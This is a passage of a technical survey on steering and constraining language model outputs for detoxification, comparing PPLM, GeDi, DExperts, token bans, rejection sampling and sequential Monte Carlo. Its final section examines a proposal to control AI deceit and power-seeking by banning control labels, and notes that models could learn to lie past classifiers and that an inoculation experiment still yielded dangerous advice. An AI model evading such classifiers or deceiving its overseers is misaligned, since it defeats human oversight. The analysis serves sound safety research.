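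$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(c \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(c \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The gradient $\nabla$ is the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's score fastest, $\alpha$ is the size of the step, and $\gamma$ controls how much the step depends on the gradient's length. The program repeats the update 3 to 10 times, computes new probabilities from the altered state, picks a token, and starts again for the next one.

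The classifier can be a single layer on top of the language model, or a list of words whose total probability the updates raise. When the updates used a list of scientific words, the model also wrote related words that weren't on the list, such as "question" and "philosophers". Adding a bonus to the listed words' logits wouldn't have this effect. Human raters judged 11% of GPT-2's texts to be on topic without steering and 47% with it.

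Without constraints, the updates soon produce nonsense that the classifier rates highly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalise the distance between the new probabilities and the original ones. They also combine the two distributions in a weighted geometric mean, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the steered one. Even with these safeguards, steering for positive or negative tone lowered the average fluency rating from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5. Generating several steered texts and keeping the best raised it to 3.3. PPLM also looks only one token ahead, and it failed completely at the rhyming task.

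PPLM's early results on toxicity were uneven. It cut the share of toxic outputs from 64% to 5% when GPT-2 was prompted with strings that an attacker had optimised to elicit racist text. With one-word prompts naming an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

### Two labels, or two models

A classifier that reads one candidate at a time would need tens of thousands of passes to score a whole vocabulary. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) get all the scores from two passes by using a small model trained with control labels as the classifier. The program runs this model once with the wanted label $c$ and once with the opposite label $\bar c$, and each run gives a probability for every possible next token. Bayes' rule turns these into classifier scores:

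$$p(c \mid s, v) = \frac{p(c)\,p(s, v \mid c)}{p(c)\,p(s, v \mid c) + p(\bar c)\,p(s, v \mid \bar c)}$$

In the referee example, suppose that both labels are equally probable after "The referee was". If the small model gives "useless" a probability of 0.01 under the civil label and 0.09 under the toxic one, the word's score is 0.01 divided by 0.10, or 0.1. If it gives "late" probabilities of 0.04 under the civil label and 0.01 under the toxic one, that word's score is 0.8. The real system also adjusts the probabilities for the length of the text.

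Dividing one label's prediction by the other's removes whatever the two have in common. Krause and colleagues trained their small model on positive and negative film reviews, then gave it the openings of book chapters. When the small model wrote the continuations itself under the positive label, raters thought more than half of them resembled film reviews. When it guided GPT-2 XL instead, the figure was 2%, and the text was still positive. Words typical of film reviews are likely under both labels, so the division does not favour them. This makes the contrast useful when the labelled data comes from a narrow source.

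The researchers also asked people to rate 100 continuations per model for toxicity, from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average fell from 1.45 for GPT-2 XL to 1.17 with guidance, and the quality ratings didn't get worse. But GeDi steers heavily. The recommended settings, which Liu and colleagues used in their comparison, raise the classifier's score to the 30th power, and a further filter removes many low-scoring tokens at each step. In that comparison, GeDi more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity.

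DExperts skips the classifier's score and uses the two predictions directly. Liu and colleagues finetuned one copy of GPT-2 on 1.4 million non-toxic comments, the expert, and another on 160,000 toxic ones, the anti-expert. With $z^+$ and $z^-$ for their logits, the steered probabilities are

$$p(v \mid s) \propto e^{z_v + \alpha(z_v^+ - z_v^-)}$$

This is close to Bayes' rule but stronger. If the two models behaved like a single model under opposite labels, the difference in their logits would represent the odds of the attribute instead of its probability. Scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 correspond to odds of 1/9, 4 and 9. In the referee example, a strength of 1 would then give probabilities of 0.02 for "useless", 0.39 for "late" and 0.59 for "Norwegian". The toxicity experiments used a strength of 2.

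Contrasting the models can catch harmful uses of words that no list of banned words would contain. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his", so the formula lowers the probability of "her". To keep the text fluent, the program first discards every token outside the original model's top-p pool, so the steering can't bring back an implausible one. Three minutes of finetuning on about 650 toxic comments, using one graphics processor, was enough to make DExperts roughly as effective as GeDi.

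Liu and colleagues also tested suppression alone, using an anti-expert without an expert. Toxicity scores still fell sharply, but perplexity doubled from 25 to 52 and the texts became more repetitive. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, steering away from negative text produced a positive continuation only 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the full method. Making text typical of negative reviews less likely doesn't specify what should replace it, and the prompt still makes a gloomy continuation likely.

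### One model with two prompts

A prompt can take the place of the expert or anti-expert. For a prefix $r$, such as an instruction, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(r \mid s, v) \propto \frac{p(v \mid r, s)}{p(v \mid s)}$$

A token that becomes more likely after the prefix is evidence of the kind of text that the prefix calls for. The language model thus acts as its own classifier, and substituting the ratio into the shared rule gives

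$$\log p_\alpha(v \mid s) = \log p(v \mid s) + \alpha\left[\log p(v \mid r, s) - \log p(v \mid s)\right] + \text{constant}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the prefix has no effect, and with $\alpha = 1$ it works as an ordinary prompt. Larger values exaggerate its effect, while negative values steer the model away from it. Two groups arrived at this formula in 2023. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, focused mainly on negative values. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, borrowed the idea from image generators and mostly used values above 1 to make a model follow its prompt more closely.

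To reduce toxicity, Pei and colleagues used a prefix describing the text that follows as containing stereotypes, threats or profanity, and set $\alpha$ to −1. A second version instead used a toxic sentence similar to the prompt. They tested both on OPT-6.7B, a 2022 model not trained to follow instructions, using 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and the 1,000 most toxic ones. The figures are average toxicity scores per continuation, so they aren't comparable with the worst-of-25 measures.

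| Method | Random prompts | Most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.152 | 0.375 |
| Prefix that announces non-toxic text | 0.200 | 0.441 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| PREADD, fixed prefix | 0.134 | 0.299 |
| PREADD, similar toxic sentence | 0.122 | 0.326 |

The prefix describing the text as harmless made the model more toxic, perhaps because it mentioned stereotypes, threats and profanity to rule them out. This weakness of plain prompting may well be specific to models that can't follow instructions. Subtracting the effect of the opposite prefix, as PREADD does, worked better. Human raters confirmed that PREADD helped, but on the most toxic prompts they still judged 44% of its continuations toxic, down from 56%.

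Strong settings again damage the text. Pei and colleagues report that values of $\alpha$ above about 2.5 or below about −2.5 tend to produce gibberish, since the formula can raise the probability of tokens that make no sense under either prompt. Restricting the choice to plausible tokens before applying the formula reduces the problem.

Following the prompt more closely doesn't always improve the answer either. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, Sanchez and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage from 74% to 81%, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 53%. On school mathematics problems, low strengths helped. At high strengths the models still gave answers in the required format, but more of them were wrong. A classifier that checked only the format would have missed these errors. The method can also steer away from a negative prompt instead of the version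 without a prefix.

DetoxiGen replaces the written prefix with 100 artificial tokens, whose numerical values Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, adjust until the model writes toxic comments. It then subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

$$p(v) \propto \max\left(0,\; p_{\text{model}}(v) + \alpha\left[p_{\text{model}}(v) - p_{\text{toxic}}(v)\right]\right)$$

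At the recommended strength of 5, the result is zero for any token to which the toxic version assigns at least 1.2 times the probability that the original model does. DetoxiGen therefore bans tokens, using a new list at every step. Raising the strength from 5 to 9 made the text steadily less fluent and barely reduced toxicity.

### The cost per token

Liu and colleagues timed several methods on the same GPU, using GPT-2 Large to generate 20-token continuations. Deng and Raffel instead estimated computation relative to an unsteered model.

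| Method | Extra work per token | Measured seconds | Estimated cost, GPT-2 Large | Estimated cost, LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 0.094 | 1 | 1 |
| PPLM | repeated passes forwards and backwards through the language model | 25.39 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| GeDi | two passes through a small labelled model | 0.276 | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | one pass each through expert and anti-expert | 0.334 | 3.0 | 1.02 |
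| RAD | 20 passes through a small reward model | – | 3.4 | 1.03 |

The estimate for PPLM is much too low for normal use because it counts only one update per token. With ten updates, PPLM took 270 times as long as unsteered GPT-2. FUDGE resembles RAD, with up to 200 passes through a small classifier. PREADD, classifier-free guidance and DetoxiGen need a second pass through the language model itself, which roughly doubles the computation regardless of the model's size.

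When the language model is large, GeDi, DExperts and RAD add almost no computation relative to the model's own, because the guide can stay small. But the guide has to share the language model's vocabulary, and in tests by Niu and colleagues, a toxic model the same size as the main one worked better than a smaller one.

### Results on GPT-2

The fullest comparison uses GPT-2 Large and 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, or 1,000 for PPLM, which is much slower. The table gives the scores that Liu and colleagues published in 2021 and those that Deng and Raffel recomputed in 2023. Variety is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

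| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, 2021 / 2023 | Toxicity probability, 2021 / 2023 | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 / 0.384 | 0.520 / 0.257 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 / 0.376 | 0.518 / 0.240 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on the least toxic web pages | 0.428 / 0.270 | 0.360 / 0.093 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 / 0.242 | 0.217 / 0.055 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
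| DExperts | 0.314 / 0.201 | 0.128 / 0.021 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| RAD, 20 candidates, strength 100 | – / 0.148 | – / 0.005 | 13.7 | 0.83 |

Changing the scorer alone halved the toxicity probability measured for unsteered GPT-2, but the order of the methods stayed the same. DExperts reduced the score most in 2021, and RAD reduced it most in 2023. Steering GPT-2 with DExperts also worked better than training it further on clean text.

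RAD's low perplexity doesn't show that it writes more fluently than DExperts, because the two papers evidently use different measurements. Even for unsteered GPT-2, one reports a perplexity of 25.5 and the other 11.3. RAD also chose from only 20 tokens at each step, which by itself excludes many improbable words. When it chose from 50, its perplexity was 19.

DetoxiGen's reported lead over DExperts is doubtful for a similar reason. Niu and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 0.115 for DetoxiGen and 0.128 for DExperts, but their figures for the earlier methods are identical to those from 2021. If they scored their own texts with a later version of Perspective API, the comparable figure for DExperts is closer to 0.021, and DetoxiGen did much worse.

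Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. The raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent. As with Quark, a small difference is expected when most continuations are harmless anyway.

Steering against the context is a harder test. The prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively gave the following shares of positive continuations:

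| Method | Positive continuations |
|---|---|
| PPLM | 9% |
| CTRL, with control labels | 19% |
| GeDi | 27% |
| DExperts | 36% |
| RAD, 50 candidates, strength 60 | 64% |

On neutral prompts, DExperts reached 94% and RAD 97%. At their strongest, these methods can largely determine the outcome when the context is neutral, but a hostile context still determines it in a large share of cases. RAD's 64% may slightly overstate its performance, because its reward model and the classifier that judged the texts were trained partly on the same film reviews.

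### Rewards and fixed biases for current models

All of these experiments used models that simply continue a text. More recent work applies the same mathematics to models that follow instructions, with aims such as correct or shorter answers. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, start from a reward $r(x)$ for a finished text $x$. If a developer wants high rewards without moving too far from the original model, the best distribution is

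$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means stronger steering. To sample from it one token at a time, the program should add $\log Z(s,v)$ to each logit, where

$$Z(s, v) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x)/\tau} \mid s, v\right]$$

is an average over all the ways in which the original model might finish the text after $s$ and $v$. If $e^{r(x)/\tau}$ is 1 for every text with an attribute and 0 for every other, $Z$ is the probability of the attribute, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule at strength 1. It also shows what goes wrong at higher strengths: the correct procedure is to raise the scores of the finished texts to a power and then average them, but the usual shortcut takes the average first.

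Calculating $Z$ at every step would take a lot of compute, and many companies don't let their customers intervene at every step. They do often offer logit bias, which stays the same throughout the answer. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the best single set of biases. They collect answers from the unsteered model, check which are correct, and estimate for each token how likely the answer is to be correct if that token appears at a random position. They then give tokens with high estimates a positive bias and tokens with low estimates a negative one.

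Such a bias can match the ideal correction only if

$$\log Z(s, v) = \delta(v) + k(s)$$

for every text $s$, where $\delta(v)$ is the token's fixed bias and $k(s)$ shifts all tokens equally. In other words, the token's merits relative to the other tokens must be the same everywhere. The condition applies equally to word bans, and a word like "kill", which is harmless only in some contexts, doesn't meet it.

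The researchers also prove a lower bound on how much a fixed bias improves the average reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound subtracts $\varepsilon\sqrt{T/8}$ from the gain, where $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the condition fails and $T$ is the number of tokens. For answers of 2,048 tokens, it subtracts $16\varepsilon$. The guaranteed gain before this subtraction can't exceed 0.25, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$, which sums differences across the entire vocabulary, is below 0.016. Such a small value is unlikely for real text, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

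The gains were small. On 5,000 competition mathematics problems, the bias raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1%. On 45 difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 22% to 29%, a difference of only three answers. Finetuning the model with reinforcement learning did better overall.

The gap between the bias and finetuning was larger when the aim was shorter answers. The bias reduced the average length of Llama's solutions from 941 tokens to 864, while finetuning reduced it to 466. For Qwen3-4B, the bias cut less than one token from an average of 1,018, while finetuning reduced the average to 276. A finetuned model can learn which steps a particular problem doesn't need, but a fixed bias treats a word the same way in every step.

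The biases for accuracy favoured digits, mathematical layout and phrases that lead to a final answer, and discouraged restating the question or drifting into teaching. The biases for brevity favoured tokens that end an answer and discouraged those that begin explanations and derivations. Cohen and colleagues warn that the brevity biases can also suppress a check or derivation that the answer needs.

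## Blocking tokens compared with excluding an outcome

Even if a developer could adapt the list of banned words to the context, a ban would still act on one token at a time, whereas the developer wants to exclude certain finished texts. Removing those texts from the model's distribution gives a different result from blocking tokens during generation. The difference can appear even in texts of two words.

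### A tree with two words

Suppose the first word is A, a hostile opening, with probability 0.6, or B, a friendlier one, with probability 0.4. The word after A is the insult x (0.5), its synonym y (0.4) or a neutral word (0.1). The word after B is x (0.1) or a neutral word (0.9). Multiplying the probabilities of the two words gives the probability of each of the five possible texts, and 58% of outputs contain an insult.

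A developer can ban x when the model chooses the second word, or let the model finish, discard the text if it contains x, and start again. The developer can also apply either method to both insults.

| Text | Original | Ban x | Discard texts with x | Ban x and y | Discard texts with x or y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A y | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| A neutral | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
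| B x | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B neutral | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| *Insults* | *0.58* | *0.48* | *0.36* | *0* | *0* |
| *Begins with A* | *0.60* | *0.60* | *0.45* | *0.60* | *0.14* |

Banning x lowers the rate of insults only to 48%, because the model often writes y instead. Discarding whole texts that contain x lowers it to 36%. If both words are targeted, either method eliminates insults, but 60% of texts still begin with A under the ban, while discarding reduces that share to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 14%.

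Discarding texts that contain the unwanted outcome leaves samples from the true conditional distribution, which is the model's own distribution given that the outcome does not occur. *AdapTrack* (2025) expresses this goal as a ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted texts, which should stay the same as before. The neutral text beginning with B is six times as likely as the one beginning with A, both in the original tree and after discarding. Under the ban on both insults, the text beginning with A becomes more likely than the one beginning with B.

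### Many words for one meaning

The first reason a ban falls short is that a meaning usually has several surface forms, different strings that express it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests. If the right answer is "computer", a model may give part of its probability to "PC", which isn't among the options, so the right answer scores too low. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this loss as the total probability of all the synonyms minus that of the listed word.

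The same difference determines what a ban leaves behind. If all the words for a meaning have a total probability of $G$ at some step, and the banned ones account for $b$ of it, the meaning's probability after the ban is

$$\frac{G-b}{1-b}$$

After A, $G$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.5, so the ban lowers the probability of an insult only from 0.9 to 0.8. If an insult were even more likely, with $G$ at 0.99, the same ban would lower it only to 0.98. Bans on an incomplete list therefore reduce a behaviour least in the contexts where it is most likely. After B, where x is the only insult, the ban removes insults entirely.

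### Contexts that lead to the behaviour

Discarding texts with x works better than banning x because it makes A less common as the first word, which accounts for the entire gap between 48% and 36%. Synonyms don't explain the gap, since a text that begins with A continues with y 80% of the time under both methods. A ban doesn't make A less common because it has no effect until the model reaches a forbidden token, and by then the earlier words are already fixed.

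Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then blocked every token that could not lead to either 00000 or one of the sixteen five-digit strings beginning with 1. About half the time, the model chose 0 as its first digit and could then only write 00000. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, although eight of the permitted strings end that way. If all 17 permitted strings were equally likely at the outset, as in a variant of the example in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), excluding the other strings would produce 00000 one time in 17, but blocking tokens would produce it half the time.

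Blocking tokens sometimes leaves a model with no good continuation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ban on words longer than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but completing the word "mortgage" would break it.

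A ban can also make very unlikely text common. In the tree, a neutral word after A goes from 6% of outputs to 60%. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, point out that this amplification has no limit, because a continuation with a probability of 0.0001 becomes certain if the ban removes every alternative. The amplification also compounds over a long text.

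### Discarding finished texts

Rejection sampling, the formal name for discarding and retrying, is exact and needs no change to the model. If a share $Z$ of the model's texts is acceptable, the program needs $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is 2.4 attempts for an insult-free text from the tree.

Discarding outputs that show a behaviour and generating again takes few extra attempts when the behaviour is rare. In the test by Surana and colleagues, about 4% of GPT-2's short continuations of non-toxic prompts scored as toxic, so discarding those would take an average of only 1.04 attempts per accepted continuation. But the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the text. Melcer and colleagues consider a model that makes an error with the same probability at every token. If that probability is 1%, an error-free text of 200 tokens would take 7.5 attempts on average, and one of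 1,000 tokens about 23,000.

Strict formats also take many attempts for each valid output. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 met the format's rules.

Several methods reuse information from failed attempts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) records every opening that cannot lead to a valid text and never generates it again, so later attempts succeed more often and the samples remain exact. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, keeps a similar record but generates each text under a ban, so its early samples are distorted and it can take very long to approach the right distribution. Of 2,000 samples for one programming problem, 1,588 were correct with ASAp and only 12 with an ordinary ban. On another problem, ASAp was still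 far from the right distribution after 2,000 samples and produced 69 correct answers, compared with 363 under the ban. The ban happened to favour the model's most likely answer in that case.

Melcer and colleagues accept some distortion to gain speed. When their program finds an error, it goes back only part of the way, usually to a recent point where the model was uncertain. They tested this on 25 requests to write without a particular vowel. Raters scored the texts 4.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.6 under a plain ban, which the model often satisfied with misspellings or Cyrillic lookalike letters. The method ran the model 4.2 times per output token, while a version of ASAp that started again after each error needed 321 runs per token and often produced only a few words.

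In a second experiment, the researchers blocked names of functions and variables that don't exist. They compared results on the 233 programming tasks where the choice of method affected StarCoder2-15B's output. The share of programs that passed their tests was 21.4% without intervention, 22.1% with a ban and 25.9% with partial backtracking, which took 8% more runs of the model.

### Estimating where a text will lead

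Lookahead avoids the retries by correcting each choice in advance. Let $g(s,v)$ be the probability that the unmodified model, continuing from the text so far $s$ and the next token $v$, will finish with an acceptable text. Using $g$ as the classifier's score in Bayes' rule at strength 1 gives the exact result. In the tree, $g$ is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Multiplying these by the model's probabilities for A and B gives 0.06 and 0.36, so A gets its correct share of 14%. A ban is equivalent to rounding $g$ up to 1 whenever any acceptable ending exists, however improbable, so it treats A and B alike. FUDGE tries to learn $g$ by training a classifier on labelled texts.

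Calculating $g$ exactly is infeasible in general, even for very simple rules. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove this for the requirement that a text end after exactly $L$ tokens. Their model first writes $m$ random zeros and ones, which set the truth values of the variables in a logical formula. If these values make the formula true, the text ends at token $m+1$, and otherwise it continues for one more token. The probability that the text has length $m+1$ is the number of solutions to the formula divided by $2^m$. Anyone who could calculate this probability efficiently could count the solutions to any such formula efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that.

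The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good estimates for ordinary text. Some requirements are also easy to meet, such as a fixed beginning, which a developer can supply as the start of the text. Exact calculation is possible for models that store only a limited amount of information about the text so far.

Researchers use this second exception by training a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model with a limited memory, to imitate the language model, and then calculating $g$ for the imitation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) combines such a model with a simple classifier to estimate the probability that the whole continuation will have an attribute such as non-toxicity. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) also uses a learned lookahead model to detoxify GPT-2, with nearly constant extra computation per token. It reports that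 some competing methods score well on fluency but produce much less varied text, which suggests that they keep producing similar safe sentences. True conditioning wouldn't cause this by itself, because it preserves the relative probabilities of all the acceptable texts.

### Weighting and revising texts

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects a ban afterwards instead of predicting its effects. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models, at a computational cost similar to beam search. The program writes several texts in parallel and repeats three steps, which Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, set out as follows:

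1. Extend each partial text by one token, chosen under the ban.
2. Multiply the text's weight by the share of probability that survived the ban at that step.
3. Draw a new set of partial texts in proportion to the weights, so that the program drops some and copies others.

If ten texts are generated in parallel with both insults banned, about six begin with A and four with B. At the second word, the ban leaves 0.1 of the probability after A and 0.9 after B. Weighting each text by this remaining probability gives the six a total of 0.6 and the four a total of 3.6, so A's share is again 14%.

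The correction is exact only if the program writes an unlimited number of texts in parallel. With a single text, there is nothing to compare, so the result is the same as with a plain ban. The number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution the ban produces and the true distribution.

In Loula and colleagues' experiments, weighting alone raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% but made no significant difference when a model had to state the goal of a plan. Also checking the content of partial answers, for example by simulating the plan, generally helped more. The researchers suspect that bans distort formal languages less than ordinary prose, so weighting may help more with a task such as avoiding insults than it did in these experiments.

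Checking a ban can itself be slow. A program can look up a list of words instantly, but a more complicated rule may require a separate check for each of more than 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues' method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, draws a token first and then checks it. If the token breaks the rule, the program removes it from the pool and draws again. After finding an acceptable token, it keeps drawing until it finds another, and estimates the surviving share of probability as

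$$\hat Z = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1}$$

where $\psi$ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptable one and $n$ is the number rejected overall. In the tree, with x banned after B, the estimate is 1 in 81% of cases, 0.5 in 9% and 0.45 in 10%. The average is 0.9, the true value. On a pattern-matching task, drawing and checking without the weights took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking every token, and was just as accurate.

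The table gives accuracy for four of the tasks, with seconds per example in brackets. Lipkin and colleagues used ten parallel texts for discarding and five for the weighted method.

| Task | No constraint | Ban | Discard invalid texts | Ban with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53% (0.8) | 57% (1.1) | 60% (2.8) | 61% (5.3) |
| JSON, a data format | 68% (2.4) | 78% (3.8) | 85% (6.2) | 90% (10.5) |
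| Goals of plans | 3% (1.1) | 18% (0.8) | 21% (4.6) | 53% (2.6) |
| Pattern matching | 57% (0.1) | 99% (0.1) | 78% (0.3) | 99% (0.4) |

Weighting helped most with the goals of plans, where the ban alone often led to dead ends. On database queries, discarding invalid texts was almost as accurate as weighting and took half the time.

Lookahead can reduce the number of parallel texts needed. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) combined sequential Monte Carlo with a hidden Markov model in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. With eight parallel texts, accuracy on database queries was 69.1%, compared with 67.2% when the program chose tokens under a plain ban. The largest Markov model slowed generation tenfold and the smallest threefold. A version that needs less computation, checking only whether a valid ending still fits within the length limit, reached 69.0%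 on the same queries and slowed generation by just 10% on another task. The approach works only with rules that a finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed number of states) can check, so it can enforce a word list but not a rule such as "contains no insult".

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead revise a finished text repeatedly. Their program writes a text and a possible replacement, both under the ban, and chooses between them according to how much the ban inflated each one's probability. A ban on both insults multiplies the probability of the neutral text beginning with A by 10 and that of the one beginning with B by only 1.1. If every proposal is a completely new text, the program always accepts a change from A to B but accepts a change from B to A only one time in nine. After enough rounds, A's share returns to 14%. In tests on formal languages, ten rounds made the estimated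 distance from the true distribution two to five times smaller than under a plain ban. Drawing more samples under the plain ban did not reduce that distance.

Another option is to train the model under the ban, as *GrammarRL* (2026) does with rewards for finished texts. The model can then learn to avoid an opening such as A, but its choices depend on the rewards as well as on its original distribution.

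### When the definition is wrong

All of these methods need a rule for which texts are unacceptable, and even exact conditioning only enforces that rule. In the tree, a developer who doesn't know that y is an insult can exclude x perfectly, and 36% of outputs will still be insulting. The share of texts containing y even rises, from 24% to 36%. In general, if the rule detects a share $D$ of outputs as insulting and misses a further share $U$, the rate after exact exclusion is

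$$\frac{U}{1-D}$$

If 4% of a model's outputs are insulting and the rule catches three quarters of them, 1.03% of outputs will be insulting afterwards.

A rule can also exclude too much. Melcer and colleagues mention harmless words that contain a swear word, such as the English town name Scunthorpe. Their method also assumes that no later text can make an error acceptable. That works for banning a letter, but a program that rejects any text beginning "You idiot" excludes both insults and sentences about what somebody shouted at a referee.

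Using a classifier to define the outcome doesn't avoid the problem. In TRACE, a text counts as non-toxic to the extent that the classifier rates it non-toxic, so calculating $g$ more accurately will steer the model more reliably towards any insult that the classifier mistakes for non-toxic text.

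## The argument for forbidding a label, premise by premise

By the time a ban on words takes effect, the earlier words may already lead towards an insult. A ban on a control label can act sooner, because the model chooses whether to write the label before it writes the passage. Roger Dearnaley (2023) based a plan for controlling AI systems on this idea in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum.

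The plan extends the "good" and "bad" labels of Korbak and colleagues to deceit, criminality, power-seeking, anger and other categories. A classifier labels the start and end of every passage in the pretraining text that shows one of these behaviours. As in their experiment, the model learns to write the labels too, and a program bans the unwanted ones. Here, the operator chooses which opening labels to ban. An operator could then prevent a customer-service bot from ever starting an angry or rude passage, but allow a novelist's assistant to do so.

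The program records a label's probability before setting it to zero. Dearnaley expected this number to work as a "warning light" that shows, token by token, how close the model came to deceit, even when a user was trying to trick it.

One reader asked why developers shouldn't simply run a classifier on the model's output and train the model against it. Dearnaley recommended running it on the output as well, but saw an advantage in labelling old text, whose human authors can't adapt to the classifier. A model trained against a classifier might learn to lie in ways the classifier misses.

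Dearnaley expected the ban to work because a language model learns to imitate many kinds of author and character, and picks one that suits the context. If it can't open a deceitful passage, it should continue as somebody who isn't lying. This argument needs five premises:

1. The labeller finds the behaviour in the training data.
2. The model learns the same boundary as the labeller.
3. The label comes before the behaviour.
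4. Text without the label doesn't teach the behaviour.
5. When the context calls for the label and the model can't write it, the model behaves differently.

### Finding the behaviour in the data

Dearnaley suggested GPT-4 as the labeller, or a cheaper model trained to copy its judgements. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on hateful statements and on replies that rebut them. It missed 20% of the hateful statements, and Perspective API's toxicity score missed 37%. Today's models probably do better, but deceit is harder to label than hate speech. "We posted your parcel on Tuesday" is a lie only if the speaker knows that nobody posted it, and the sentence doesn't show what the speaker knows.

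Sentences that a labeller misses stay in the training data as ordinary text. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep medical knowledge out of a model, notes the same problem with classifiers that filter documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), who also tried to keep a model from learning medicine, found a partial remedy in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Even a poor classifier worked well if they lowered its threshold, so that it marked more text, and used enough computing power, though the lower threshold causes more false alarms. Missed text may also matter less in medicine, since a model has to read a lot to learn it. A model that already knows the facts may need few examples to start misstating them.

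In a second essay, *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024), Dearnaley suggested that several models could check one another. If each of three models behaves well 99% of the time, at least two behave well 99.97% of the time. As Dearnaley acknowledges, this works only if their errors are not correlated, and models trained on the same labels would share any errors caused by what the labeller missed.

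### Learning the same boundary

A model that predicts labels becomes a classifier itself, and it may classify some text differently from the labeller. Dearnaley proposed having the trained model label a sample of its own training data and comparing its labels with the originals. This would reveal differences on the training data but not on unfamiliar prompts.

The closest recent experiment is *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, by O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026). They added a token for a "quarantine" mode to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They first trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in this mode and normally outside it. They then trained it on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sporting advice. During this second stage, the system prompt (the operator's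 standing instructions) contained the new token.

The researchers chose a special token partly because developers can ban it. But in their tests they left the token out of the prompt and did not study banning it while the model generates text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Dearnaley's plan.

The model didn't learn exactly the boundary that the documents described. In a version of the experiment that used reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and receives rewards, prompts that negated the quarantine instruction often still produced bad behaviour. So did prompts with an English synonym in place of the token, although the results varied widely between training runs.

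Training on more documents didn't reliably help either. Without the token in the prompt, a model trained on 300 million tokens of these documents gave dangerous advice 26% of the time, and one trained on 1.8 billion did so 38% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the many examples of bad behaviour eventually influenced the model more than the statement that such behaviour belongs in quarantine.

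### Putting the label first

Suppose a customer in a story asks whether a parcel has gone out, and the story so far makes clear that it is still on the shelf. With a probability of 0.3, the model writes the opening label for deceit and then answers "Yes, on Tuesday". With a probability of 0.7, it writes no label and answers "Not yet". If a program bans the label, the model always answers "Not yet".

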